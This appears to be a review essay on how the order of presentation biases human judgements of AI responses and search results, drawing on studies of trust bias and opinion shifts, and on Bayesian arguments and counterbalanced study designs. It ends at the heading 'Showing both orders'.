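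For AI responses, this explanation applies mainly to numerical ratings, because a rater who only has to say which of two responses is better has no scale to learn. A rater giving scores might give an excellent answer a 4 out of 5 at the start of a session and an equally good one a 5 an hour later.

### How one item changes the score of the next

The previous item can influence a score in two opposite ways. In a contrast effect, the next item looks worse after a good item and better after a bad one. In assimilation, the rater uses the previous score as an anchor and adjusts too little, so the next score ends up too close to it.

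Contrast and assimilation can both occur within a pair when the first response becomes the standard for the second. Suppose one response deserves an 8 and the other a 5, and contrast moves the second score away from the first by 20% of the difference. The scores are 8 and 4.4 if the better response comes first, and 5 and 8.6 if it comes last. The gap is 3.6 points in either order, instead of the true 3. Such contrast exaggerates the difference between the responses without favouring either position on average, while assimilation would make the difference look too small.

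Carryover from one task to the next is easier to measure. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017), in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, tested whether a worker's previous score helped to predict her current one after taking the item's quality into account. For numerical scores, they fitted

Current score = β₀ + β₁(previous score) + β₂(reference score) + noise

The reference score came from experts or the average of many workers. If workers judge each item independently, β₁ should be zero. A positive value suggests assimilation, and a negative value suggests contrast or the gambler's fallacy, in which someone who has just answered "true" feels that "false" is due.

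Workers alternated too much when judging whether one sentence followed from another and when saying which of two events happened first. Both tasks had only two possible answers. Among reasonably accurate workers, β₁ was −0.17 in the first task and −0.57 in the second, on the log-odds scale. If a worker had a 50% chance of giving a particular answer after a different one, her chance of giving it after the same answer would be about 46% in the first task and 36% in the second.

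The third dataset is more relevant because it contains ratings of AI output, though from the machine translation systems of 2013. At least 15 workers scored each batch of 100 translations by moving a slider that started in the middle. This time β₁ was positive. For good workers it was 0.030, meaning that a translation scored 0.03 standard deviations higher when the previous score was one standard deviation higher. For workers who failed the quality checks, it was 0.192. Among good workers, β₁ also fell with practice, from 0.044 in the first third of a batch to 0.015 in the last third.

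Those coefficients are small, but Mathur and colleagues also found that translations shown after a high-quality one scored 0.18 standard deviations higher than those shown after a low-quality one. They consider this enough to change the ranking of systems in the worst case. A coefficient of 0.03 would explain only about 0.07 of that 0.18, so the rest may have come from less careful workers or from good translations that happened to follow other good ones. Averaging 15 workers' scores still left a gap of 0.12, because all of them saw the translations in the same order.

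Carryover from one translation to the next was not expected to affect the ranking of the systems much, because they appeared in random order and each followed good and bad translations about equally often. The scores of individual translations were still biased, which matters when developers use them to train an automatic metric. Someone who controlled the order could also lower a rival system's score by always showing its output after a bad translation.

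Mathur and colleagues, however, found no significant carryover among the better workers who rated news headlines for several emotions, perhaps because workers gave six other ratings before scoring the same emotion again. The dataset was also small, so the analysis could have missed a weak effect.

More recent evidence comes mostly from ratings of other kinds of text. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), one annotator reported giving texts lower subjectivity scores after several highly subjective ones in a row, which would be a contrast effect. This is one person's impression, but the paper cites similar order effects in 2024 studies of product reviews and hate speech. Expectations may contribute to such effects. In *Better than expected*, Rigoli and Dolan discuss a model in which an option in a sequence seems more valuable when it is better than people expected, even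 if the options are equally good.

Pairwise votes should suffer less from contrast between tasks, because a bad pair would make both responses in the next pair look better. The gambler's fallacy could still affect them. A rater who has chosen the left response four times in a row may feel that the right one is due, particularly if she suspects the researchers are looking for people who always click the same side. Her votes would then depend on position even though she favoured neither side overall. Researchers could test for this in any dataset that records each rater's votes in order, by checking whether raters switch sides more often than the quality of the responses and their usual preference for one side would predict.

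## How does a ranked display change what people trust?

In most evaluation studies the order of the responses is random, so raters have no reason to think the first one is better. Search engines are designed to put the most relevant results at the top, which gives users a reason to favor the first result. Users would have the same reason if an AI assistant ranked several of its own answers, and the order could then affect what they believe as well as what they choose.

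If a tax assistant gives a user four answers to a question about a deduction, with its best guess on top, the order could make her more confident in the top answer, change her opinion of the assistant, or make her less likely to read the other three. Researchers measure trust in a single answer by asking people to rate it or by seeing whether they adopt it. They measure trust in the system by asking about its ability or fairness. *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)* (Epstein, Robertson and colleagues, 2017) cites a 2012 survey in which 66% of search engine users called search engines a fair and unbiased source of information. Willingness to check is easier to observe directly, from how long people look at a list and how far down they go.

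### Seeing a result and trusting it

In *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback* (2005), Joachims, Granka and colleagues had students answer ten questions using Google while a camera tracked their eyes. The students looked at the top two results about equally often but clicked the first one much more. Google might simply have put the better result first, so the researchers ran a second phase with 22 students. One group saw Google's own order, another saw the top two results swapped, and a third saw the whole page reversed. None of the students suspected a change. Separate judges then compared how promising the results looked.

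These are the pages in the normal and swapped groups on which a student clicked just one of the top two results:

| More promising result | Clicked the first | Clicked the second |
|---|---|---|
| First | 34 | 2 |
| Neither | 20 | 4 |
| Second | 15 | 9 |

The more promising result got 94% of these clicks when it was first and 38% when it was second, a position effect of about 57 points. When the judges found the two results equally promising, the first got 83%, close to the top suggestion's share in Copilot Arena. The first result also got 11 of the 14 clicks on such pairs in the swapped group, where Google's top result was shown second, so the preference is unlikely to come from a quality difference that Google detected and the judges missed. These figures are rough because all the clicks came from a few students.

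Joachims and colleagues conclude that users trust Google's ranking, an effect they call trust bias. Some of this effect may have a simpler cause, judging by their eye-tracking data. In the first phase, students who clicked the top result had looked at the second one beforehand only 57% of the time, though the true figure is probably a little higher because the tracker missed some glances. In the other cases, they had apparently stopped at the first acceptable result, which requires no special trust in Google. If we therefore remove 43% of the first-place clicks on pairs of equally promising results, about 11 are left, against 4 for second place. First place still leads, but with so few clicks the difference could be chance. The experiment is much better evidence that position affects clicks than that trust is the reason.

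Clicks still contain useful information about quality. When a student skipped one result and clicked another below it, the judges agreed with that preference about 81% of the time in the first phase, while two judges agreed with each other 89.5% of the time. The same group's 2007 paper, *Evaluating the accuracy of implicit feedback from clicks and query reformulations*, describes clicks as "informative but biased" and finds that such comparisons also work across a series of reworded searches.

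### A formula for clicks

Researchers can separate attention from trust by treating a click as the result of two steps. In the simplest version, described by Vardasbi, Oosterhuis and de Rijke (2020), in *When Inverse Propensity Scoring does not Work*, a person clicks a result only if she examines it and it is relevant:

P(click) = P(examined at this rank) × P(relevant)

Here rank affects only the chance that she looks. To allow for trust, the formula needs perceived relevance, which can also depend on rank:

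P(click) = E × [hR + f(1 − R)]

E is the probability that a user examines a result, and R is the probability that the result is relevant. If she examines it, she judges it relevant with probability h if it is relevant and f if it is not. E, h and f can vary by rank.

For example, suppose that everyone examines both of the top two results and that each has a 50% chance of being relevant. People recognise a relevant result 90% of the time at either rank, but they mistake an irrelevant one for relevant 40% of the time in first place and 10% in second. The first result then gets a click 65% of the time and the second 50%. The same gap could appear without any effect of trust if people examined the second result only 77% as often as the first.

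Eye tracking can distinguish these cases because it estimates E. Researchers can also distinguish them by putting a useless result at the top. Such a result has R = 0, so the simpler formula predicts no clicks at any rank, while the version with trust predicts a click rate of E × f, or 40% in first place in this example. Trust therefore adds clicks that a result would not otherwise get, and Vardasbi and colleagues prove that giving more weight to clicks on rarely examined results cannot correct for these extra clicks.

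A vote between two AI responses differs from a click because the rater usually has to pick something, but the same distinction applies. A response can lose because the rater didn't read it properly, or because she read it and judged it more harshly than she would have in another slot.

### What people do when the ranking is bad

When the researchers reversed the order of Google's results, students seemed to notice something was wrong. They looked at more results, and the average rank of the ones they clicked went from 2.66 to 4.03. If they had clicked the same results in the reversed list of ten, the average would have been 8.34, so it moved only about a quarter of that distance. Some may have found an acceptable result sooner, but the results they clicked were also less relevant on average.

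Pan, Hembrooke and colleagues (2007), in *In Google we trust*, report that students checked a degraded ranking more carefully but still succeeded less often. The experiment used the same three arrangements as the 2005 paper, and all five people who wrote that paper worked on this one, so we shouldn't count it as independent confirmation. Guan and Cutrell (2007), in *An eye tracking study of the effect of target rank*, similarly report that when they moved the correct result down the page, people searched for longer but found it less often, so extra checking helps but doesn't fully make up for a bad order.

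Schultheiß, Sünkler and Lewandowski, in *We still trust in Google, but less than 10 years ago*, repeated the experiment in 2016 with 25 students in Germany. Google's top result received about 80% of first clicks in its usual place, 55% in second place and 50% in tenth place, at the bottom of the page. The students spent an average of 16.5 seconds looking at a normal page and 37.6 seconds looking at a reversed one. The extra time probably explains why the top result received only slightly fewer first clicks in tenth place than in second.

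In Schultheiß and colleagues' statistical analysis, position influenced where students looked more than relevance did, but relevance had much more influence on what they clicked. The researchers suggest that people may have become better at searching since the earlier study, but the comparison is weak evidence of this. Most of their students were in library and information studies or related subjects, and some may have taken courses on web searching. The students also rated the relevance of each result themselves after finishing the task, while the earlier study used separate judges. By then the students knew which page had answered the question, and they may have rated a result highly because they had clicked it.

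### Can order change opinions?

Biased rankings can change people's opinions, which is more serious than leading them to click a bad link. Epstein and Robertson's 2015 paper, *The search engine manipulation effect (SEME) and its possible impact*, describes five experiments in two countries in which biased rankings shifted the voting preferences of undecided people by 20% or more. In one experiment with more than 2,000 Americans, the shift was 37.1%, and only 8.6% of participants showed signs of noticing the bias.

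Epstein and colleagues used the same general procedure in 2017 with the 2015 British election. Participants read short, neutral biographies of David Cameron and Ed Miliband and said whom they would vote for. They then used a mock search engine for up to 15 minutes and answered again. Everyone had access to the same 30 real web pages, half favouring each candidate. For one group, the list ran from the most pro-Cameron page to the most pro-Miliband page. A second group saw the reverse order, and a third saw pages that alternated between the two candidates.

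The main measure compares the number of people who chose the favoured candidate before the search (x) and after it (x′):

Vote shift = (x′ − x) / x

Among the 1,200 people who received no warning about the ranking, the shift was 39.0% in the two biased groups. This figure is the increase in the favoured candidate's votes, not the share of people who changed their minds. If 100 voters start out evenly split, a 39% increase takes the favoured candidate from 50 votes to about 70, which is still a large effect for one short search.

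Later experiments found shifts on other subjects and with videos. Epstein and Li (2024), in *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?*, recruited people without strong views on artificial intelligence, fracking, or whether people are born gay. The shifts were 25.0%, 30.9% and 17.8% respectively. The 25.0% shift in the AI experiment means that the number of people choosing the favoured view rose from 124 to 155 out of 246, or from 50% to 63%. *The Video Manipulation Effect (VME)* (2024) reports a shift of 51.5% from the order of YouTube videos about two candidates.

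The groups also read different things, so trust in the ranking may not explain all of this. Few people can read 30 web pages in 15 minutes, and clicks fell steeply with rank, so people in the pro-Cameron group read mostly pro-Cameron pages. They might have moved towards him just as far if a friend had handed them the same few articles. In terms of the click formula, order could have changed opinions entirely through E.

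In Epstein and Li's AI experiment, people's trust in the favoured view rose by 1.02 points on a ten-point scale, and their trust in the opposing view fell by 0.49. They also rated the favoured view 1.25 points more persuasive. These ratings show that people came to trust what they had read, but not whether its place in the list made it more credible. To find out, researchers could give everyone the same few pages in the same order and tell only half of them that a search engine had ranked the pages.

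### Warnings about a biased ranking

The 2017 study also tested two kinds of warning, each with another 1,200 people. One was a banner above the results stating which candidate the ranking favoured. The other added a label beside every result to show which candidate that page supported.

| Warning | Vote shift | Showed awareness of the bias |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.0% | 8.1% |
| Banner | 22.1% | 21.5% |
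| Banner and labels | 13.8% | 23.4% |

The banner alone reduced the shift by a little over two-fifths, and the banner and labels together reduced it by nearly two-thirds. Only the alternating order prevented the shift entirely. The awareness figures are minimums, because the researchers counted only people who said something about the results had bothered them and then used a word such as "biased" or "slanted".

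These results are some evidence that trust matters separately from reading. The labels led people to open more of the lower results, so they may have worked by changing what people read. With the banner alone, the shift fell by 17 points, but there was no clear change in which pages people opened or how long they spent on them. People seem to have read much the same pages and believed them less. The banner also named the favoured candidate, so some people may have guessed the experiment's purpose and adjusted their votes.

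Without a warning, people who noticed the bias shifted by 67.9%, compared with 36.8% for those who didn't. Epstein and Li suggest that people may have too much faith in computer output. But those who noticed weren't a random group, and they also opened more of the lower results, so they may have differed in other ways. We can't conclude that noticing the bias made them more susceptible to it.

Other features of the page can affect how much people check. *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)* (2022) describes an experiment that added an answer box, which gives a direct answer, to a biased list of results and measured clicks and search time as well as votes. It reports that answer boxes can reduce the number of results people click, a change that a study measuring only votes would miss.

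### Would the effect survive outside the experiment?

The conditions of the British election experiment favoured a large effect. About 86% of the participants were in the United States, so most had little stake in the result or reason to have followed the campaign. They rated their familiarity with Miliband at 2.8 out of 10. They couldn't change the search query, and the researchers had selected the 15 most one-sided pages for each candidate and sorted them almost perfectly. Real voters can search again, talk to other people or leave the subject alone for a week.

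A mock search engine has the advantage of letting researchers assign the order of results at random. Real search rankings change constantly and differ between users, so it is hard to know what anyone saw. The experiments are good evidence that order can shift weakly held opinions, but poor evidence about how many votes it shifts in a real election. Epstein also co-wrote the 2015, 2017 and 2024 studies, so replications by unconnected teams would add more than another experiment by his team.

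Participants voted again straight after searching, so we don't know how long the change lasts. *The “multiple exposure effect” (MEE)* (2025) reports larger shifts after repeated exposure to content with the same bias, and *The Multiple Platforms Effect (MPE)* (2025) describes the combined impact of those exposures as additive. This partly addresses the concern, since people search many times before an election, but the combined effect could still fade before polling day. To find out, researchers would have to question the same people again weeks later.

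### Several AI answers to one question

When one AI model produces several answers, a contradiction between them reflects on the model, whereas a bad search result reflects mainly on the website that published it. Lee and colleagues (2024), in *One vs. Many*, studied this with 252 people. Each participant guessed which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science, then read one, two or three passages from an AI assistant. Some passages gave the correct answer, the United Kingdom, and others gave Germany. Eighteen people read each of the 14 possible sequences.

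Afterwards, participants rated the AI's capacity on a seven-point scale and answered three questions about the content. Lee and colleagues also counted how many people gave up their own first answer when it conflicted with the AI's, using the majority answer if the AI gave two.

When all the passages agreed, 54 of 57 people (95%) switched to the AI's answer. They included 18 of the 19 who had been right at first and then read only wrong passages, though some of them had probably been guessing. When three passages disagreed, only 38 of 54 people (70%) switched to the majority answer. The number of passages made little difference when they agreed: 14 of 15 people switched after one passage, all 21 after two, and 19 of 21 after three.

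Disagreement also lowered people's opinion of the AI, by about 0.16 standard deviations. One participant said you can't trust an AI that gives a different answer in each passage, though others still found its reasoning sound. But disagreement improved people's scores on the content questions by 0.13 standard deviations, and several participants said the contradiction had made them stop and think. Lower trust in the system can therefore go together with more careful reading. The evidence on whether people check the AI's answers is indirect, because participants weren't allowed to look anything up.

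The benefit seems to depend on how much people have to read. With two passages, disagreement improved comprehension, but with three it had no significant effect. Lee and colleagues used their data to simulate AI models that were right between 50% and 98% of the time. Two passages led to better comprehension than one at every level of accuracy, while three led to worse comprehension than one until accuracy was close to 100%. Lee and colleagues suggest that people with three passages skimmed or followed the majority. One participant was confident that the answer was Germany because two of the three passages gave it.

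The order of the passages also mattered. When the first passage was wrong, people scored 0.25 standard deviations lower on the question about the main answer. That is at most about 13 percentage points, because the standard deviation of a right-or-wrong score can't exceed 0.5. The effect is modest compared with position effects in search, and only the results from the 144 people who saw a mixture of right and wrong passages can separate the effect of order from the effect of accuracy. The analysis also assumes that people read from left to right.

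Lee and colleagues do not report an effect of order on the AI's perceived capacity. This makes sense because a wrong passage can damage trust only if the reader realises it is wrong, and in a pilot study only about 20% of people knew or could guess the answer. Most participants would not have known whether the first passage was right, but they were somewhat more likely to believe whichever answer they read first. The contradiction made the AI look unreliable in either order.

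### When the errors come early

Early errors could have a different effect when people use an AI model repeatedly and learn after each answer whether it was right. Suppose that someone's trust T is a number between 0 and 1, and that she updates it after every answer:

New T = T + w(outcome − T)

The outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and w is the weight she gives to the latest answer. Her trust starts at 0.5, w is 0.2, and two of the first ten answers are wrong. After ten answers, her trust is 0.89 if the errors come first, because the eight right answers that follow raise it again, and 0.59 if the errors come last. With a constant w, late errors lower her final trust more than early ones do.

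Early errors do more lasting harm only if something else happens too. She might make up her mind after a few answers and hardly revise her opinion, which means w falls quickly. She might stop using the model after two bad answers and never see the eight good ones. Or the early errors might make her check later answers more carefully and catch mistakes she would otherwise have missed. An experiment could distinguish these explanations by moving the same errors to different points in a session and measuring trust, use and checking after every answer instead of only at the end.

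Lee and colleagues studied a single question, so we can't use their result for a wrong first passage to determine which pattern is more common. The first of three passages on one page is also not equivalent to the first of ten answers over a week.

### Order, number, disagreement and labels

A ranked set of AI answers differs from a single answer in several ways at once. If people trust the set less, the cause could be any of them, so an experiment has to vary each one separately:

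| Feature | What to change | What to keep the same |
|---|---|---|
| Order | The slot of each response | The responses and any labels |
| Number | How many responses appear | Whether they agree, and how many are right |
| Disagreement | Whether the answers conflict | The number of responses |
| Rank label | Whether a response is marked "recommended" | Its slot and its content |

Disagreement is the hardest to isolate, because changing one answer usually also changes how many are right. Lee and colleagues accounted for this by including the share of correct passages in their statistical analysis. They varied order, number and disagreement, but they didn't present the passages as a ranking. In the search experiments, participants saw what looked like a ranked list, but it contained web pages instead of AI answers. None of these experiments measured what happens when people see several AI responses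 and believe the system has put the best one first.

We can't fill that gap by combining the two sets of results. People who trust a search engine's ranking have usually had years of experience with it, while an AI model that ranks its own answers may use the same faulty knowledge to write and rank them. A "recommended" label could also make people rely more on the top answer, which would do more harm if the model had ranked its own mistake first.

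In a direct test, researchers could show everyone the same responses in the same slots. They would tell one group that the order was random, a second that the system had put its best answer first, and a third nothing. If trust in the ranking matters, the second group should adopt the top response more often than the first. The third group would show what people assume about an unexplained list. Another version could attach the "recommended" label to each slot in turn, to separate its effect from that of position. Bink, Zimmerman and Elsweiler used a related design for medical searches with 96 people, varying whether a boxed answer appeared above the results and whether it was credible. For AI responses, researchers could keep the lower answers folded and count how many people open them.

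## Is it irrational to let position affect a judgement?

Whether a position effect is a mistake depends on how the order came about, and on what the person is trying to achieve.

### Why order shouldn't change a belief

The main argument that letting position affect a judgement is a mistake comes from Bayesian updating, the standard mathematical rule for revising beliefs. A rater starts with the odds that response A is better than response B and multiplies them by a likelihood ratio for each piece of evidence. This ratio is the probability of the evidence if A is better, divided by its probability if B is better.

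Final odds = starting odds × L₁ × L₂

Suppose a reader starts at even odds on whether response A or B is better. What she reads in A favours A by three to one, and what she reads in B favours B by two to one. If she reads A first, her final odds on A are 1 × 3 × ½ = 1.5, or a 60% chance that A is better. If she reads B first, they are 1 × ½ × 3, which is also 1.5. Halfway through, her belief in A would be 75% if she started with A and 33% if she started with B, but the difference disappears once she has read both.

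Jacobs (2025) proves the general result in *Commutativity of probabilistic belief revision*. In one example, bird counts from two successive years change an estimate of the local mix of species, and the estimated share of crows ends up at about 51% whichever year's count comes first.

Gardiner's *The Commutativity of Evidence* applies the same principle to disagreement, and argues that a common view violates it. On that view, you should move towards the opinion of anyone who is as good a judge as you are. Suppose you are 80% sure of something and move halfway towards the opinion of each person you meet. Meeting someone who is 20% sure and then someone who is 60% sure leaves you at 55%, while the opposite order leaves you at 45%, because the last person you meet gets the most weight.

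If swapping two responses changes a rater's verdict but gives her no new information, at least one of her verdicts doesn't fit the evidence. The exception is an exact tie, when the evidence makes each response equally likely to be better. Always choosing the left response is then as good for her as any other rule, though it can still distort a study that shows the responses in a fixed order.

The swap must give her no new information, because order is sometimes informative. Jacobs gives the example of two sentences, "Alice is sick" and "Bob visits Alice". In that order, Bob seems kind, but in the opposite order, it sounds as though his visit may have made Alice ill. Readers take the order of the sentences as a clue to the order of events, so the two versions give them different evidence.

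Order can also matter under Jeffrey's rule, a way of updating beliefs on uncertain evidence. Suppose that one look at some code leaves a rater 80% sure that it runs, and another look leaves her 60% sure. Under this rule, her final confidence is whichever figure came last. But each figure also reflects what she believed before that look, so reaching the same two figures in the opposite order would take different evidence. Jeffrey's rule therefore doesn't justify favouring a slot.

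Research on how people update their beliefs over time has concentrated on whether order matters, according to *The Structure of Sequential Updating* (Sarnoff, 2025). People often fail this test by letting order affect their beliefs. In *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993), people gave too much weight to the latest evidence when the evidence was mixed, even after training meant to help them understand the task.

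### Do experts manage to ignore order?

Professional philosophers should be good at ignoring irrelevant differences between cases. *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2015) compared 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Everyone read two versions of the trolley problem, in which someone can save five people from a runaway boxcar by causing one other person's death. In the Switch version, the rescuer diverts the boxcar onto a track where it will kill one person. In the other version, the rescuer either pushes a hiker into its path or drops someone there through a trapdoor.

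Participants rated each action from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad). Switch averaged 3.2 when it came first and 4.2 when it came second. When Switch came first, 24% of participants rated it the same as pushing the hiker, compared with 45% when it came second.

The order effect was about as large among philosophers as among other participants. It was no smaller among philosophers who specialised in ethics, already knew the problem or had a settled opinion about it, though the study could have missed small differences between groups of philosophers. Half of the participants were told to reflect and had to wait 15 seconds before answering. They spent a median of 98 seconds on the first scenario, twice as long as those without the delay, but order affected them just as much.

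This doesn't prove that the philosophers were irrational. Horne and Livengood (2017), in *Ordering effects, updating effects, and the specter of global skepticism*, distinguish judgements people make before they have seen every case from those they make afterwards. Someone who rates Switch after another case may have learned something from that case. *Order Effects in Bayesian Updates* describes a model in which this happens to a Bayesian who believes two questions are related. But 77% of the philosophers already knew the trolley problem and the main principle that philosophers use to explain it, so it is hard to see what they could have learned in a minute or two.

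A better test is what people say after reading both cases, and the results conflict. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) found in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* that order also influenced which general principles philosophers endorsed. Support for the principle that killing someone as a means is worse than killing someone as a side effect was 62% in one order and 46% in the other. In the 2015 study, it was 59% and 62%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

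Raters normally vote between two AI responses after reading both, so what they learn along the way can't justify a position effect in the vote. If a rater scores one response before seeing the other, though, learning could justify a different score than that response would have received if read second.

The philosophers' results also suggest that researchers shouldn't rely on expertise or a request to think carefully to remove position effects. In *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, Horvath and Wiegmann tested five effects of wording and context on moral philosophers and laypeople. Describing the same outcome as saving five people or killing one had a clear effect only on the laypeople, but another change of wording still affected the philosophers. They conclude that expertise may help with some biases, but nobody can tell in advance which ones.

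### When position is evidence

A rater can have good reason to favour a slot if someone who knows about quality chose the order. Suppose that an AI system shows two responses and puts the better one first 70% of the time. Before reading anything, a user who knows this should give the first response odds of 7 to 3. If what she then reads favours the second by two to one, the odds become

7/3 × 1/2 = 7/6

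The first response is still slightly more likely to be better:

| How the order came about | Chance that the first is better, before reading | After evidence of two to one for the second |
|---|---|---|
| The system puts the better response first 70% of the time | 70% | 54% |
| Random | 50% | 33% |

This is consistent with the Bayesian result, because the slot is one more piece of evidence, and its factor of 7/3 has the same effect wherever it comes in the multiplication. The user may favour a response because the system put it first, but not because she read it first. She should reach the same conclusion if she starts at the bottom of the page.

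She should switch to the second response only if her reading favours it by more than 7 to 3, or about 2.3 to 1. Suppose her reading always favours one response or the other by two to one, so her own judgement is right two-thirds of the time. She would do better to choose the first response every time, which would make her right 70% of the time.

That calculation assumes the user and the system make independent mistakes. If both overrate long answers, the ranking partly repeats her error, and multiplying by the full 7/3 would count the same evidence twice. She also needs a good estimate of the system's accuracy. If it is right only 55% of the time rather than 70%, evidence of just over 1.2 to 1 should be enough to change her mind.

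### When reading on isn't worth the time

In the example above, the user's reading never changes her choice, so she could save time by not comparing the responses. Even without a trustworthy ranking, reading another response can take more effort than the likely benefit justifies. Economists study this trade-off in models of rational inattention, in which people decide how much information is worth the effort of taking in.

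Suppose that AI responses to routine requests appear in random order, that their quality is equally likely to be 5, 6, 7, 8 or 9 out of ten, and that each extra point saves the user 30 seconds of later work. If the first response is a 7, the second has a one-in-five chance of being one point better and a one-in-five chance of being two points better. Reading the second response therefore gains the user 0.6 points on average, which saves 18 seconds of later work, but reading it takes 45 seconds.

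| Quality of the first response | Average gain from reading the second | Time that gain saves | Best decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.0 points | 60 seconds | Read on |
| 6 | 1.2 points | 36 seconds | Stop |
| 7 | 0.6 points | 18 seconds | Stop |
| 8 | 0.2 points | 6 seconds | Stop |
| 9 | 0 | 0 | Stop |

She should stop reading after the first response four times out of five. On average, the response she uses is then 0.4 points lower in quality, which means 12 seconds of extra work, but she saves 36 seconds of reading. She ends up with the first response about 82% of the time, although she doesn't believe it is any better.

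Gossner, Steiner and Stewart (2020), in *Attention Please!*, analyse a more general version in which someone studies one item at a time, gradually revises her opinion of each, and chooses the first that seems good enough. They prove that drawing her attention to an item makes her more likely to choose it, even if it is the worst available. This happens because several items might meet her standard if she studied them for long enough, and extra attention to one helps it get there first. Their main model takes that standard as given, so it shows the effects of stopping early. Whether she has good reason to stop early still depends on weighing the effort of further study against its benefits, as above.

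The proof also requires that the person choosing can reject every option, as the programmers in Copilot Arena could by continuing to type. Someone who has to pick one of two responses can rule out the first and take the second without reading it. Gossner and colleagues find that extra attention can then make a bad item less likely to be chosen. In a forced choice, stopping early should therefore favour the first slot when the first response is good and the second slot when the first response is bad.

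### The same habit in a randomised study

Both of these arguments can justify a user's habit of taking the first response, but the habit causes errors in a study that randomises the order. The user whose own judgement is right 67% of the time would be right 70% of the time if she always chose the first response in the system's ranking, but only 50% of the time if the order were random.

Readers favour the first item in a list even when its position is unrelated to its quality. In *It's Good to Be First*, Feenberg, Ganguli and colleagues (2017) studied a weekly email that lists new economics papers for more than 23,000 subscribers. The order depended on when each paper finished its administrative checks, and was effectively random with respect to quality. The paper listed first still got 33% more views and about 30% more downloads.

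Feenberg and colleagues think subscribers skimmed the first few titles because they were short of time, though subscribers may instead have assumed that the top paper was more important. The researchers' explanation fits some evidence that the effect was weaker in summer, when readers may be less busy. Skimming makes sense for someone who wants one interesting paper, but it makes her clicks poor evidence of which paper is best.

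A rater's job is to find out which response is better, so stopping early has different consequences for her than for a user. If she used the stopping rule from the numerical example, she would vote for the worse response in 24 of every 100 pairs, and the researcher would have 24 wrong labels. A user who made the same choices would lose 12 seconds per request on average.

Stopping early may still be in the rater's interest. If she earns a fixed fee per comparison and never learns whether she was right, reading the second response takes time and gains her nothing. Her behaviour could then be rational even though the votes are wrong. The cause would be that her pay doesn't depend on what the researcher needs.

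Even a justified preference for one position is a problem if the researcher wants to know how good the system's ranking is. A rater who starts out 70% confident that the first response is best, and never finds evidence stronger than two to one, will always vote for the first response. A ranking that is right 70% of the time would then look perfect. The researcher needs to know what she found in the responses, separate from her prior belief.

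### Rankings that learn from choices

The same problem can build up over time if a system ranks responses by how often people have chosen them. Suppose that two equally good answers compete for the top slot, the one with more past choices always goes there, and 60% of users take whichever is on top. The leader then tends to pull further ahead. Once it is ten choices ahead, the chance that the other answer ever draws level is

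(0.4 / 0.6)¹⁰ ≈ 0.02

An early lead that arose by chance will almost certainly last, and after thousands of choices it will look like strong evidence that one answer is better.

A worse answer can also stay on top. Suppose the better answer wins 65% of choices when it is on top and 45% when it is at the bottom, so it would win 55% in a balanced test. If the worse answer gets ten choices ahead and is therefore shown on top, it wins 55% of the choices from then on, as long as it stays ahead. The chance that the better answer ever catches up is (0.45 / 0.55)¹⁰, or about 13%.

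Gossner and colleagues prove a related result for one person who chooses repeatedly and learns from experience. Under fairly general conditions, steering her towards an option early on never reduces the number of times she will have chosen it by any later date. Early steering can therefore keep affecting her choices after it stops.

The economics papers that happened to be at the top of the email later received 27% more citations, and many people treat citations as a sign of quality. If a search engine then ranked papers by citations, its users would have some reason to trust the order, but part of it would come from the papers' chance positions in the email. Since September 2015, each individual announcement has listed the papers in a new random order, so the same paper is no longer at the top for everyone.

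## How should responses be ordered in a human evaluation study?

Random order in an evaluation study works like the new random order in the economics email. It gives no model an unfair advantage, but position can still decide many of the votes.

When raters compare two responses, researchers can assign the order in four main ways:

| Assignment | What it removes | What it costs | What it leaves |
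|---|---|---|---|
| Random order for each rater and pair | Any systematic advantage for one model | Almost nothing | Chance imbalances, and votes that depend on position |
| Exactly half of the comparisons in each order | Chance imbalances as well | Planning, and restrictions on group size | Votes that depend on position |
| Both orders, shown to different raters | Imbalance within each pair | At least two raters per pair | Disagreement between raters, mixed up with position |
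| Both orders, shown to the same rater after a delay | Differences between raters as well | Twice as many judgements per rater | Memory of the first verdict, and ordinary inconsistency |

### Random assignment

Software can randomize the order of responses as it builds each page. *PANEL* (Spanio, Poltronieri and Rocamora, 2026) describes an open-source platform that laboratories can run on their own servers and that offers balanced random, blocked or counterbalanced assignment.

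The order should be randomized separately for each rater, even when several people judge the same pair. If they all see the same order, adding raters makes the bias in the majority vote worse, because they all lean the same way. Suppose three people see two equally good responses in the same order and the majority decides. If each person has a 54% chance of choosing the left response, it wins 56% of the time. If each has an 82% chance, it wins 91% of the time.

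The order of the tasks needs shuffling too, since one judgement can influence the next. *SIPO* (2025), a paper on training image generators, shuffled its 200 comparisons separately for each group of annotators. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark for advertisements inside AI responses, shuffled its tasks for each participant and never asked about the same advertised product or company twice in a row. The translation ratings showed that averaging doesn't remove carryover when everyone sees the same order, so shuffling for each participant is safer.

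### Exact counterbalancing

With random assignment, one model can still appear on the left more often by chance. In a study of 100 comparisons between two equally good models, X and Y, X might be on the left 60 times. If raters choose the left response 54% of the time, X wins about 51 comparisons, which hardly matters. If they choose it 82% of the time, X wins about 56. Exact counterbalancing prevents this imbalance by putting each model on the left 50 times.

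Left and right positions have to be balanced within each pair of models. If X is always on the left against Y and always on the right against Z, it may be on the left in half of its comparisons overall but still have an advantage over Y and a disadvantage against Z.

Exact balance also restricts the size of a study. *LLMAdBench* compares four versions of a response in six pairs, and randomizes which version in each pair goes on the left. Each version appears in three pairs, so it can't be on the left in exactly half of them. Exact balance would require a second set of six pairs with the sides reversed. *MAESTRO* (2026), a study of chat assistants with graphical interfaces, balanced four task sets and four versions of the interface, so it needed participants in multiples of 16. Dropouts upset this balance, so the software should give the next participant whichever order is furthest behind.

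The benefit of balancing the order depends on how strong the position effect is. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) tested AI judges that chose a score from a list, and varied the order of the list. With ten judgements per item, scores from balanced orders agreed with human ratings better than scores from a single fixed order in 8 of 12 tests. Those eight tests involved the judges with the strongest position bias. The other four showed no clear difference.

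### Showing both orders

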